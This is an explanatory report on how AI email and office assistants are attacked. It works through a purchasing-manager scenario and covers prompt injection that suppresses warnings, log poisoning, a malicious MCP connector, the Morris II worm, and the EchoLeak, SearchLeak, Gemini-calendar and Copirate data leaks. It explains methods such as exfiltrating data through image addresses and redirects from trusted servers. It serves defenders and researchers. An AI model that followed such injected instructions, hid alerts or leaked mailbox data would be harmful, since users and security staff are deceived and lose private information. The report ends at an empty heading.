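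The ten runs add less certainty than they seem to, because Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero. Each run was therefore close to a repeat of the one before. He tested only one email and one model, and deliberately left out every safeguard. His write-up describes an isolated laboratory system built in the most vulnerable way possible, which does not support his claim to ReversingLabs that the measurement proved the attack reliable in production conditions.

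The test also concerned a deadline and a contact, not a security warning, and the hidden text replaced almost the entire content of the email. Removing one line from an accurate summary is a different task. The purchasing manager would notice a wrong price and date as soon as she opened the thread, but if only the warning were missing, she might not notice even when she quickly compared the summary with the original.

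### What happened with security logs

A larger study measured the suppression of real evidence of attacks, but in security logs rather than email. Logs record events on a computer network, such as attempts to sign in or requests to a website, and security staff increasingly use language models to summarise them. An intruder can add text to a log just by making a request, because the system records the text of the request.

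Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, generated artificial logs in which 120 of every 200 entries recorded an attack, such as an attempt to break into a database. They added an instruction to each of these 120 entries and had GPT-4o mini process the logs. They tried four kinds of instruction against four levels of defence, and tested three tasks: labelling each entry, summarising it and recommending a response.

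For summaries, an injection counted as successful if the model accepted the instruction, omitted the attack, or judged the activity harmless despite contrary evidence in the log. Most successful injections either falsely claimed the authority of a security manager or imitated a verdict that the system had already reached.

| Defence | False authority | Imitation verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond a basic instruction to the model | 49% | 96% |
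| Log text marked as untrusted data | 44% | 75% |
| The same marking, plus a filter for suspicious words | 35% | 27% |
| The same marking, plus a restricted output format | 24% | 38% |

Pandey and Bhujang report that, with the weakest defence, 96% of the summaries produced in response to the imitation verdict omitted the attack, softened it or concluded that no action was necessary, but none carried an explicit "benign" label. Software that searched the summaries for that label would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks.

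The reported rate of explicit labels for the imitation verdict is zero under all four defences, but that figure is doubtful. The paper quotes a summary from a successful attack of this kind that describes the log entry as routine traffic "classified as benign". Perhaps the scoring counted only labels in a particular format. If so, a simple search for the word "benign" might have caught more of the attacks than the zero implies. The 96% doesn't depend on how the researchers counted labels, but it combines omission with softening, and the paper doesn't report the two separately.

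They also did not test the malicious entries without added instructions, which would have shown how often the model overlooks an attack unprompted. Their failed injections are a rough substitute for that test. Instructions that merely looked like encoded text never succeeded in the summaries, and direct commands to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in only 7% of cases with the weakest defence. The model therefore reported nearly all of the attacks despite these instructions, which suggests that the imitation verdict caused most of the 96%.

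The restricted format made the model choose from prepared statements, so it could not repeat the attacker's words. It could still choose a harmless statement for a dangerous event, and the imitation verdict succeeded 38% of the time. The word filter did slightly better against this attack, but the gap of 11 percentage points is not much larger than each figure's margin of error, which is seven to nine points.

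A prose summary was much easier to corrupt than a label. With the weakest defence, the imitation verdict succeeded in 96% of summaries but made the model label an attack as harmless in 17% of cases. A summary requires the model to choose what to mention and how strongly to put it, so the injected text has more ways to affect the result. But false claims of authority corrupted 68% of labels. If email assistants behave in the same way, the wording of an attack might determine whether it is easier to remove a warning from the manager's summary or to change the message's priority mark.

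GPT-4o mini is an old model, and older results can overstate or understate the current risk. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator based on earlier research. It predicted that blunt commands would corrupt 92% of labels when the defence was weakest, but the real model rejected every such command.

### From a log entry to an email thread

In the log study, each malicious entry contained both the evidence of an attack and the instruction to ignore it, and the same intruder wrote both. In Gibney's test, too, the true figures and the hidden text were in the same email. The purchasing manager's situation also differs because the warning comes from a colleague, while the hidden instruction is in the supplier's message. To suppress the warning, the attacker's text has to change how the model treats what someone else wrote.

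It seems possible for a stranger's email to remove a colleague's warning from a summary, since the model receives the whole thread as one sequence of text. In Permiso's tests, an instruction in an email led Copilot to look up recent Teams messages, so injected text can affect more than the message that contains it. But neither Gibney nor Pandey and Bhujang measured how often a stranger's email can remove such a warning, and the rate can't be worked out from their figures.

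Some attackers have tried the simpler version, in which a message hides its own danger. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks—not for humans, but AI* describes malware written to make AI security tools report that they found no malware, and phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text to mislead AI filters. Sublime Security, which found the padded emails, did not see the tactic work.

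A safeguard could also hide a warning by accident. Gemini may leave a message out of a summary if it detects malicious content, and Outlook's Summarize button refused to summarize some of Permiso's test emails. Suppose the manager's colleague forwards the supplier's suspicious email, hidden instructions included, with his warning at the top. An assistant that left out the message for safety would also hide the warning, unless it told her what it had left out and why. Nobody appears to have tested how often this happens.

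### Warnings filed out of sight

An accurate summary does not help the manager if the warning never reaches her inbox. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test in which the company's staff played attackers who had already taken over an employee's account. An unusual sign-in can trigger an email alert to the account's owner, which could expose the attackers. They asked Copilot to create an inbox rule that sent every sign-in alert to the Deleted Items folder, and it did.

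This was an account takeover, not an attack on the assistant, and the intruder could have made the same rule by hand in the settings. Barracuda presents the method as an old one that Copilot makes quicker and easier. The test shows that the assistant can hide security warnings on request, but not that an outsider could cause this by sending an email. The email would have to contain an indirect prompt injection, and Copilot would have to create the rule without a person stopping it.

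An inbox rule lasts, but most attacks on summaries affect only one summary, so they are not poisoning. They would become poisoning if, for example, the supplier's message caused the manager's assistant to record that she had already verified the new bank details. The assistant might then describe every later warning about the account as a query she had settled.

Zhang and colleagues' memory tests don't show whether this would work, because agents acted on false memories about money more readily than on those about cybersecurity, and a note that the manager has checked a supplier's account involves both. Such a note also reads more like routine office administration than an instruction to ignore danger.

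### How an accuracy score can hide missing warnings

An organisation might hope to discover suppression by checking how accurate its assistant's summaries are. The difficulty is that real security alerts are rare. In an invented example, an assistant writes 1,000 summaries, of which 10 concern real alerts, and every summary is correct unless it omits an alert. Overall accuracy is then:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - a \times m$$

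Here $a = 0.01$ is the share of summaries that concern an alert, and $m$ is the share of those alerts that the assistant omits. Suppose an attack raises $m$ from 2% to 50%.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts omitted, on average | 0.2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Alerts reported | 98% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.98% | 99.5% |

The assistant now misses half of the real alerts, but its overall accuracy has fallen by less than half a percentage point. A reviewer who checked 100 random summaries would have about a 39% chance of finding at least one omission, while a reviewer who checked ten summaries of known alerts would have a 99.9% chance.

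Even that second check could miss a narrower attack. An attacker who wants to hide only the warning about the manager's supplier can make the assistant omit that alert and treat the other nine as before. The assistant would then report about 88% of alerts, and its overall accuracy would still be 99.88%. A reviewer who looked at all ten alerts would probably find just one missing, and an unpoisoned assistant would also miss at least one in ten about 18% of the time.

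## Redirecting messages and payments

Redirection means changing who receives a message, where a reply goes or which account a payment reaches. If a summary leaves out the warning about the supplier's new bank details, the purchasing manager's firm loses money only when somebody pays the wrong account.

Suppose the firm pays for the 400,000 contract in four instalments, and the supplier's first invoice, for 100,000, arrives in July. The manager asks her assistant to forward it to accounts with a request to pay and to thank the supplier. An attacker could redirect this exchange in four ways:

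- **Changed recipient.** The assistant addresses the message to the attacker, perhaps at an address that differs from the real one by a single letter. It could also leave the recipient alone and set a different reply address, so that the supplier receives the email but the supplier's answer goes to the attacker.
- **Hidden copy.** The assistant, or the software that sends its mail, adds the attacker as a blind copy (BCC). The intended recipient gets the message as usual.
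- **Forwarding rule.** The assistant creates a standing instruction in the mailbox that sends some or all new mail to the attacker.
- **Altered bank details.** The message goes to the right people but contains the attacker's account number.

These need different permissions and leave different traces.

| Form | Permission the assistant needs | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Changed recipient or reply address | To send mail, or to fill in the address fields of a draft that the user sends | The wrong address in the sent message. Many mail programs don't display a separate reply address until somebody replies. |
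| Hidden copy | The same, unless the sending software adds the copy itself | The extra address in the mail server's delivery log and usually in the sender's copy, but not in the recipient's |
| Forwarding rule | To change mailbox settings | The rule itself, and an entry in the audit log if the organisation keeps one. The forwarded messages may not appear in the sent folder. |
| Altered bank details | Only to write text | The account number in the message, and later in the payment record. The delivery log looks normal. |

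Altering bank details needs the least permission and could cost the most money. An assistant that a firm has blocked from sending mail, filling in address fields and changing settings can still write the wrong account number. In Barracuda's invoice example, the false change of payment details would have appeared in a summary, so the assistant would not even have had to draft an email.

### The connector that copied every email

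In September 2025, hidden copies went out with real emails. Koi Security, which sells software that screens add-ons, traced them to an MCP server called postmark-mcp. An MCP server is a connector that lets an AI assistant use an outside service. MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

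Postmark delivers email for other businesses' software. It offered a connector on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but had not published one on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. A developer unconnected to Postmark copied the code and put it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked properly, but the next, 1.0.16, contained an extra line that blind-copied every email sent through the connector to the developer's own address. OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records the same finding from Google's open-source security team.

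The language model worked normally throughout. In the manager's case, it would produce a request to send an email to the supplier. The connector would add another address and pass the request to Postmark, Postmark would deliver both copies, and the connector would report success. The model would never receive the extra address, so if the manager asked her assistant who had been sent the email, it would name only the supplier. If she had to approve each message first, she would approve the model's request, which was correct. Safety tests on the model would not detect the problem because the connector added the address.

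The postmark-mcp attack was a conventional attack on the software supply chain, and any program that sent mail through the package would have leaked that mail. It was not poisoning in the strict sense, because the attacker did not corrupt anything the assistant had learned, stored or retrieved. But it had the same lasting effect as poisoning, and the mailbox would have looked just as normal.

Koi estimated the exposure from the download rate. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of these was a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

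$$1{,}500 \times 0.2 = 300 \text{ organisations}$$

$$300 \times (10 \text{ to } 50) = 3{,}000 \text{ to } 15{,}000 \text{ emails a day}$$

Koi calls this a guess, and it seems too high. The Hacker News (2025) reported only 1,643 downloads in total. The package's developer uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). The package was then about ten days old, so the "weekly" figure covers nearly all its downloads. Some of those were of the harmless versions, and one organisation can download a package many times. The dates also don't fit Koi's description of a tool that victims had trusted for months, since the harmless versions were available for only two days.

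Nobody has published a count of the stolen emails. Postmark's statement gives no figure, although its delivery records should contain the hidden address because the mail went through its service. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and advised users to check their email logs. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, which prevented new downloads, but existing installations would have kept copying mail until users removed them.

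### Messages that spread between assistants

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested an attack that needs only an email, whereas the postmark-mcp attacker had to persuade people to install something. They named their attack Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. A computer worm copies itself from one machine to the next, and Morris II does this using ordinary text.

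The malicious email contains instructions for the model to copy those instructions into whatever it writes and to add private information from the user's other messages. The assistant stores this email with the user's other mail. When the user later asks for a draft on a related subject, the assistant retrieves the malicious email and the model follows its instructions. If the user sends the draft, the next recipient's assistant stores the same instructions.

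The researchers built their own email assistant on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave it 100 emails from each of 20 Enron employees and planted the malicious email in every mailbox. The assistant then wrote new emails from a subject line, expanded drafts and answered incoming messages, with 1,000 trials of each task. The attack succeeded in a trial if the assistant retrieved the malicious email, copied its instructions word for word and disclosed at least one private item. When the model received 20 stored emails as context, the attack succeeded for about 20% of replies and expanded drafts, and less often for emails written from a subject line.

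From this, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant with every fifth email. That figure depends heavily on how small the mailboxes were. Retrieving twenty emails meant retrieving a fifth of the mailbox, so a message picked at random would also have reached the model about 20% of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000 messages, that chance would be 0.2%. An attacker can improve those odds by tailoring each email to a particular question, as Chang and colleagues did, but a worm has to be retrieved for many people who ask about different things.

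The model reliably copied the text once it had read it. In a second experiment, the researchers passed the malicious email along chains of 20 employees and ensured that each assistant retrieved it. The model copied the instructions and disclosed data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh transfer. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model received. The rate after 20 transfers also differed between models and was about 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024.

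In Morris II, the email program set the destination and the model wrote only the text, so the private data went to whomever the user was already writing to, not to the attacker. The manager's ceiling price might appear at the bottom of an email to a rival supplier, for example. The data was also unreliable. When the researchers asked only for email addresses, 26% of those the model listed were not in the messages it had read, and this rose to 37% as they gave it more messages. An earlier version of the research came closer to redirection. According to Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024), instructions embedded in an image made the assistant forward the message to other people.

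Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) later presented a revised version at a computer security conference, reporting in the abstract that each infected assistant compromised 20 more within one to three days. They again used a test network of email assistants, whereas many of the manager's correspondents may have no assistant, or one that ignores the instructions.

The test assistant also differed from commercial products in that it had none of the filters that Google and Microsoft describe. The researchers did not attack any existing product because they wanted to avoid releasing a worm. The copied instructions and the list of private data were visible in the assistant's draft. Attackers can make the instructions invisible, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a person who read the draft could still see the data.

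Later research has not demonstrated a worm on a public email system either. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack on Falcon3, a newer model that anyone can download. The attack still worked, but again in an assistant built for the purpose. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on the public version of Google's assistant. The researchers used an email to trigger a leak and explained how the same method might support a worm, but they did not run one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that Morris II is feasible but that the original study is not evidence of a worm on public email systems. It adds that "zero click", a common description of such attacks, means only that the user doesn't have to open a file or follow a link. The assistant must still store the message, retrieve it and act on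 it without being stopped.

A worm is easier to detect than most of the attacks in this field because it copies itself. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares each draft with the emails the model had read and warns the user if the draft and the emails share too much text. It caught every malicious draft in the main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless ones. They did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. The filter would also be of little use against altered bank details, because changing one account number leaves no long passage to match.

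### Two tampering advisories from Microsoft

Software companies treat unwanted changes by mail assistants as security flaws. In 2026 Microsoft published two such flaws, which it classified as "tampering", its term for a breach of integrity. Each has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

| | CVE-2026-42893 | CVE-2026-55145 |
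|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 May 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
| Product | Outlook for iOS | Copilot in Outlook |
| Access the attacker needs beforehand | None | Some |
| Possible harm to integrity | High | Low |
| Possible harm to confidentiality | None | High |
| Severity score | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Microsoft's advice | Update the app | Turn on labels for external senders |

Both attacks require the user to take some action, which Microsoft does not specify. When Microsoft published the flaws, it knew of no real attacks using either one.

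The May flaw is the clearer example of an integrity fault because its ratings mean that an attacker could change something important without reading anything private. The one-sentence description in MITRE's catalogue entry, *Microsoft Outlook for iOS Tampering Vulnerability* (2026), attributes the flaw to command injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which allows an unauthorised attacker "to perform tampering over a network". Command injection is a general category of flaw in which software fails to keep outside text from acting as a command.

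The description does not identify what an attacker could alter, which might have been a draft, a recipient, a summary or a calendar entry. The high rating does not settle the question, because the scoring system allows it whether an attacker can change everything or only a few things with serious consequences. Others have guessed. Cybersecurity Help's *Command Injection in Outlook for iOS* (2026) claims that the flaw lets an attacker run any command on the system, which goes well beyond Microsoft's description and may be an inference from the category name.

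The July flaw is harder to interpret. Despite its title, Microsoft's *Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* rates the risk of disclosure higher than the risk of alteration. This may be because an attacker could alter the assistant's behaviour to obtain data, but Microsoft does not confirm this. Microsoft advises labelling external senders so that its software can isolate untrusted content before Copilot receives it, which suggests that the attack arrived in an email from outside. Yet MITRE's *Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) refers to an "authorized attacker", someone who already has some access.

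Companies often withhold such details so that attackers cannot use a flaw before customers have installed the fix, but this also prevents customers from checking for past damage. The manager's firm could update Outlook on every phone in May and still not know whether to look through old messages for wrong recipients, changed figures or something else. The two advisories are therefore good evidence that outsiders could alter something through these assistants, but they do not show that anyone could redirect a message or a payment.

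### The July invoice, drafted or sent unattended

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) distinguishes email assistants that leave the final decision to the user from those that write and send messages on the user's behalf. This difference matters greatly for some forms of redirection but not at all for others.

Suppose an attacker has made the manager's assistant store the attacker's account number as the supplier's. When she asks for the payment request in July, the assistant writes to the right person in accounts with the right amount and invoice number, but the wrong account number. If the assistant only drafts the email, she can compare the account number with the one on the invoice. But she is unlikely to know the number by heart, and the details she does know are correct, so she may see no reason to check. If the assistant sends the request without her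 review, the colleague in accounts is the first person who could notice the error.

In an invented example, the manager overlooks the wrong number half the time, and accounts overlooks it one time in ten. The chance that the firm pays the attacker is then:

$$\text{draft only: } 0.5 \times 0.1 = 5\%$$

$$\text{sent unattended: } 1 \times 0.1 = 10\%$$

On an invoice for 100,000, the average loss is 5,000 with the draft and 10,000 without it, assuming the accounts staff check equally carefully in both cases. If they check less carefully because they know the manager has approved the request, and miss the false number one time in five, the average loss with the draft is also 10,000. The false number also stays in the assistant's memory, so the next three invoices carry the same risk.

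The user has a better chance of noticing a changed recipient, since the address is at the top of the draft and she knows her colleagues' names. She loses that chance if the assistant sends emails without her review. Reading the draft won't reveal a hidden copy that a connector adds afterwards, as postmark-mcp did. A forwarding rule doesn't involve a draft, so the risk depends on whether the assistant can change the mailbox settings without her agreement.

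A changed reply address can also deceive a careful manager. If she doubts the account number and has the assistant email the supplier to confirm it, the supplier receives her question, but the answer goes to the attacker. The attacker can then confirm the false number from an address similar to the supplier's. She can avoid this by calling the supplier on a number she already had, because the call involves neither the assistant nor the mailbox.

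## Leaking mailbox data without an obvious message

A redirected email leaves a wrong address behind, but an attacker who only wants to read private data may not need to send an email. Suppose the purchasing manager has told her finance director, in an internal email, that the firm could pay up to 430,000 for the renewal. If that number reached a log on the supplier's web server, the supplier would know the most it could charge, and her sent folder would look normal.

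Since 2025, researchers have demonstrated leaks of this kind in assistants from Microsoft and Google. Both companies have fixed the flaws, but the cases are similar enough to show what an attacker needs.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) lists them as follows:

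- **Access to private data**, which is often the reason for giving a model tools in the first place.
- **Exposure to untrusted content**, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model.
- **A way to communicate outward** that could carry data to the attacker.

An email assistant has the first two as soon as it can read a mailbox, because a mailbox contains both private messages and messages from strangers. In the manager's case, the private data is her email to the finance director, and the untrusted content is the supplier's offer. If the offer contains hidden instructions to find the firm's limit and pass it on, the assistant needs only a way to do so. Removing any one of the three conditions would stop the leak, at a cost:

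| Condition removed | What happens to the attack | What the manager loses |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot read internal mail. | It may follow the instructions, but it has no limit to find. | Drafts that take the firm's own position into account |
| The assistant cannot read mail from outside. | It never receives the instructions. | Summaries of suppliers' offers |
| The assistant can only show text on her screen. | It may put 430,000 in its answer, but only she sees it. | Automatic sending, web searches, and images from outside |

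The removal has to be complete, because even a forwarded copy of the supplier's offer, for example, would restore the second condition. Blocking the assistant from sending mail doesn't close the third route if the manager sends a draft that contains the secret, as could happen with the Morris II worm.

The trifecta also describes only leaks that begin with an attacker's text, so it does not cover the postmark-mcp connector. An assistant that cannot communicate externally could still soften the manager's drafts or leave out a warning.

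Designers can realistically control only one of the three conditions, the outward channel, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up of a conference talk by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. He argues that no fix can guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions. Microsoft had already restricted Copilot's outward channel before the attacks of 2025 and 2026, and each attack depended on a gap in those restrictions.

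### How an image can carry data out

A web address identifies a server, but it can also contain other text. When someone searches a shop's website for a desk lamp, the address of the results page usually includes the search words. The server receives the whole address and normally records it.

When a page includes an image from another server, the browser automatically contacts that server as soon as it displays the page. Marketing companies have long used this to find out who opens their emails. They add an invisible image with a different web address for each recipient, then check which addresses appear in the server's records.

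An assistant's answer often appears in a browser, or in a program that displays text the same way, and can include links and images. An attacker can instruct the model to add an image whose address contains the private data. When the answer appears, the manager's browser requests the image, which sends her ceiling price to the attacker's server. The server can return a blank image or nothing. Her mail program hasn't sent a message, so nothing appears in her sent folder.

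A link can carry data in the same way, but only when the user clicks it. If the assistant has a tool for opening web pages, it can make the request itself, without the user's browser. Web addresses are limited in length in practice, so the method suits a price, a password or a subject line better than a whole mailbox.

Rehberger dates the first chatbot leaks of this type to 2023, when he reported one in Microsoft's Bing Chat. He says Microsoft was the first company to acknowledge and fix the problem. The makers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT later did the same. One common protection is a list of trusted servers, and the browser refuses to load images from any others. This protection fails if a server on the list forwards requests to one that isn't.

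### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Security found such a gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It published the attack, which it named EchoLeak, on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711).

The attack had five stages:

1. The attacker sent the target an email with instructions for Copilot. The wording got past a classifier, a program that Microsoft used to recognise injected instructions.
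2. The target asked Copilot about a subject that the email covered, and Copilot retrieved the email.
3. The model followed the instructions and picked out sensitive information from the material it had in front of it.
4. It wrote this information into the address of an image in its answer. Filters should have removed the image, but they missed it.
5. The target's browser requested the image through a Microsoft service that was on the trusted list, and that service passed the request to the attacker's server.

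The target did not have to open the email or click on anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the example of an email that mentioned guides for new staff or rules on leave, subjects that employees often ask about. One email could cover several subjects, making Copilot more likely to retrieve it for an ordinary question. Aim's claim that the attack did not rely on specific user behaviour is slightly overstated, because someone who never asked about any of those subjects would not have triggered it.

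The attack could also keep Copilot from citing the malicious email as a source, according to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). Copilot's source references would normally help a user trace an odd answer. The manager would ask what the supplier had proposed and receive a sensible answer that cited only genuine messages.

EchoLeak could expose whatever was in the model's input when the user asked the question. SecurityWeek describes this as information from the user's earlier chats with Copilot, but Aim includes everything in the model's current context. The manager's ceiling price would be at risk if she had mentioned it earlier in the conversation, or if Copilot had retrieved her email to the finance director along with the supplier's offer. An unrelated password in a two-year-old message would probably not be in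 the input unless the instructions also made Copilot search for it.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives EchoLeak's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack of the same name as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" means that organisations were using the product in their daily work, not that criminals used the attack. SecurityWeek describes EchoLeak as a method that attackers could have used, and neither SecurityWeek nor Willison reports a theft from a real organisation or gives a success rate. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that one email could start a leak from a commercial assistant, but it does not show how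 reliably the attack worked.

### SearchLeak

In June 2026 Varonis, another security company, described an attack on the same product as EchoLeak, but with the instructions arriving in a link rather than in the mailbox. *SearchLeak* (2026) explains how one click could send data from a victim's mailbox to an attacker.

The link opened Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's mail, meetings and files. Such a link can contain a search query, so the page opens with the results displayed. Copilot treated the query as instructions, and the attacker used it to tell Copilot to find an email and put part of its contents into an image address.

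Two older kinds of flaw then let the data out. Copilot's software made answers safe only after the model had finished writing them, but the browser displayed the text as it arrived and requested the image before that step. The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was on the trusted list, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses.

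Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak required the victim to click the attacker's link. However, the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so a manager who checked where links go might still have trusted it. She would have seen Copilot working for a moment and perhaps an odd answer, but by then the data would already have leaked.

SearchLeak also let the attacker choose what to look for. EchoLeak depended on the user asking a question that brought the malicious email and useful data together, whereas SearchLeak could start its own search through everything the victim had permission to open. Varonis lists meeting notes, salary information and the security codes that websites send by email, which may remain valid for several minutes, among the possible targets. The published demonstration took only the subject line of one email. This would be enough to steal a code that appeared in the subject line,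 but it is weaker evidence that the attack could extract long documents.

Microsoft disclosed the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis described it. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) states that the company had already fully fixed the flaw and knew of no exploitation. The Next Web also reports that Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use.

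### Why a critical flaw scored 6.5

Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical, the highest of its four ratings, but gave it a medium score of 6.5 out of 10. The label and the score come from different systems. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security companies use worldwide. For an attack that harms only confidentiality and stays within one system, its formula reduces to:

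$$\text{score} = 6.42\,C + 8.22 \times V \times A \times P \times U$$

The result is rounded up to one decimal place. Each letter stands for a rating that the system converts into a number:

- $C$ is the loss of confidentiality. A high loss counts as 0.56.
- $V$ is where the attacker can strike from. An attack over the internet counts as 0.85.
- $A$ is how complicated the attack is. A simple one counts as 0.77.
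- $P$ is the access the attacker needs beforehand. If none is necessary, this counts as 0.85.
- $U$ is 0.62 if the user has to do something and 0.85 if not.

With Microsoft's ratings for SearchLeak, the calculation is:

$$6.42 \times 0.56 + 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 = 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430$$

This rounds up to 6.5. If SearchLeak had needed no click or other action from the user, $U$ would be 0.85 and the score would be 7.5.

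The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw at 7.5. The Next Web reports 6.5 from both Microsoft and the database. The change history on an independent tracking site, in an entry also titled *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), supports The Hacker News. On 8 June, it shows, the database added its own analysis, which differed from Microsoft's only in assuming that the attack needed no action from the user. Microsoft's score fits the attack better, because Varonis describes the user's click as essential.

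An attack that fits this formula can score at most 7.5, because SearchLeak already had the highest possible value for everything except the click. EchoLeak's 9.3 must therefore reflect some further harm, such as damage to integrity or an effect beyond the original system.

Microsoft's label for SearchLeak follows its *Security Update Severity Rating System*, which rates a flaw by its "worst theoretical outcome" and treats the likelihood of exploitation separately. The worst outcome here was the theft of anything the victim could open. The attack needed a click, which makes that theft less likely but doesn't reduce its severity.

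This explains how the two ratings can differ, but not fully why Microsoft chose "critical". Microsoft's table of ratings for AI systems reserves that label for prompt injection that steals data without any user interaction, and rates theft that needs one or more clicks as "important", one level lower. Microsoft describes the table as a guideline and has not explained why it rated SearchLeak higher. One possible reason is that its reward programme for Copilot flaws also uses a separate classification for online services, which *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) introduced.

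Publication policy may also make the "critical" label look more common than it is. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to publish critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act, but it made no such promise about less serious flaws. A firm reading these notices may therefore see mainly critical flaws, and cannot use the label to tell which of them exposed the most data. The individual ratings behind the score are more useful because they show whether the user had to act and what kind of harm was possible.

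### A calendar entry as the way out

In January 2026 Miggo Security published an attack on Google's Gemini that needed no outside web server. The Hacker News reported that the attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions did nothing until the target asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's schedule. Gemini then read the invitation, summarised the target's private meetings for a chosen day, and wrote the summary into a new calendar event, while giving the target a harmless answer.

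Many companies' calendar settings let the attacker see the new event and read the summary in it. The attack depended on how the target's organisation shared calendars, whereas EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent the data to a server the attacker controlled. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

A list of the purchasing manager's meetings could reveal almost as much as a price. Suppose the supplier invites her to a call about the renewal, and she asks Gemini whether she is free on Tuesday. The new event might show that she is meeting a rival supplier that morning and the finance director in the afternoon. The supplier would learn that she has an alternative and roughly when she will decide.

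A ban on outside images would not have stopped this leak, because the data never left Google's calendar. The same problem arises wherever an assistant can write something that an outsider can read, such as a shared document or a comment. Praetorian, a security company quoted by The Hacker News, says the same of any field, log, database entry or file that a model can change. For the third part of the trifecta, a firm therefore has to consider both which websites the assistant can contact and who can read what it writes.

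### Copirate 365

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Gemini attack were each designed to collect data once. An attacker who can also plant a false memory might keep collecting it. Rehberger demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot and called the compromised assistant "Copirate".

He first showed a single leak, in which a user opened a malicious Word document that someone had shared and typed only a greeting to Copilot. Hidden instructions in the document made Copilot search the user's mail for a particular message and display a preview of a small web page. As the preview loaded, it sent a request containing the text of the email. He demonstrated similar leaks in the desktop and online versions of Word and in Excel. Copilot could expose the mailbox from outside the mail program because it had permission to search the user's mail.

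His second demonstration combined the leak with a false memory. The user uploaded what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Copilot wrote a normal summary, then asked whether it had been helpful. Whether the user answered yes or no, Copilot stored an instruction from the document as a memory. In later conversations, whenever the user entered a password or code, Copilot displayed a preview that sent it to Rehberger's server.

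In Microsoft 365 Copilot, one attack combined the false memory with the leak. The assistant read the untrusted document in one conversation and received the private data in another, so these two parts of the trifecta don't have to be in the same conversation. A firm might have the manager start a new chat for confidential work to keep them apart, but the stored instruction would still apply there. If she then typed that her limit was 430,000 and asked for a draft, a similar memory about prices could have made the assistant send the number out.

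The combined attack had a narrower reach than the single leak. It captured secrets that the user typed or pasted into Copilot, but Rehberger did not show a stored instruction that searched the mailbox again in every new session. He notes that Copilot in Outlook had no memory feature when he last checked, a few months before publishing the write-up.

He found similar flaws in the consumer version of Copilot, where he planted false memories and made the assistant send out its stored memories. He is not sure that both flaws existed at the same time, so he does not claim a lasting leak for that product.

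Microsoft grouped the findings under CVE-2026-24299. MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives the score as 5.3, which is lower than SearchLeak's because Microsoft rated the attack as complex, reducing $A$ in the formula from 0.77 to 0.44. Microsoft's ratings also cover only harm to confidentiality. That suits the single leak but understates the harm in the second demonstration, in which an attacker changed how Copilot behaved in every later conversation. According to STAR Labs' tracking page *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), Microsoft labelled this flaw critical too and recorded no exploitation.

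### CoSnitch

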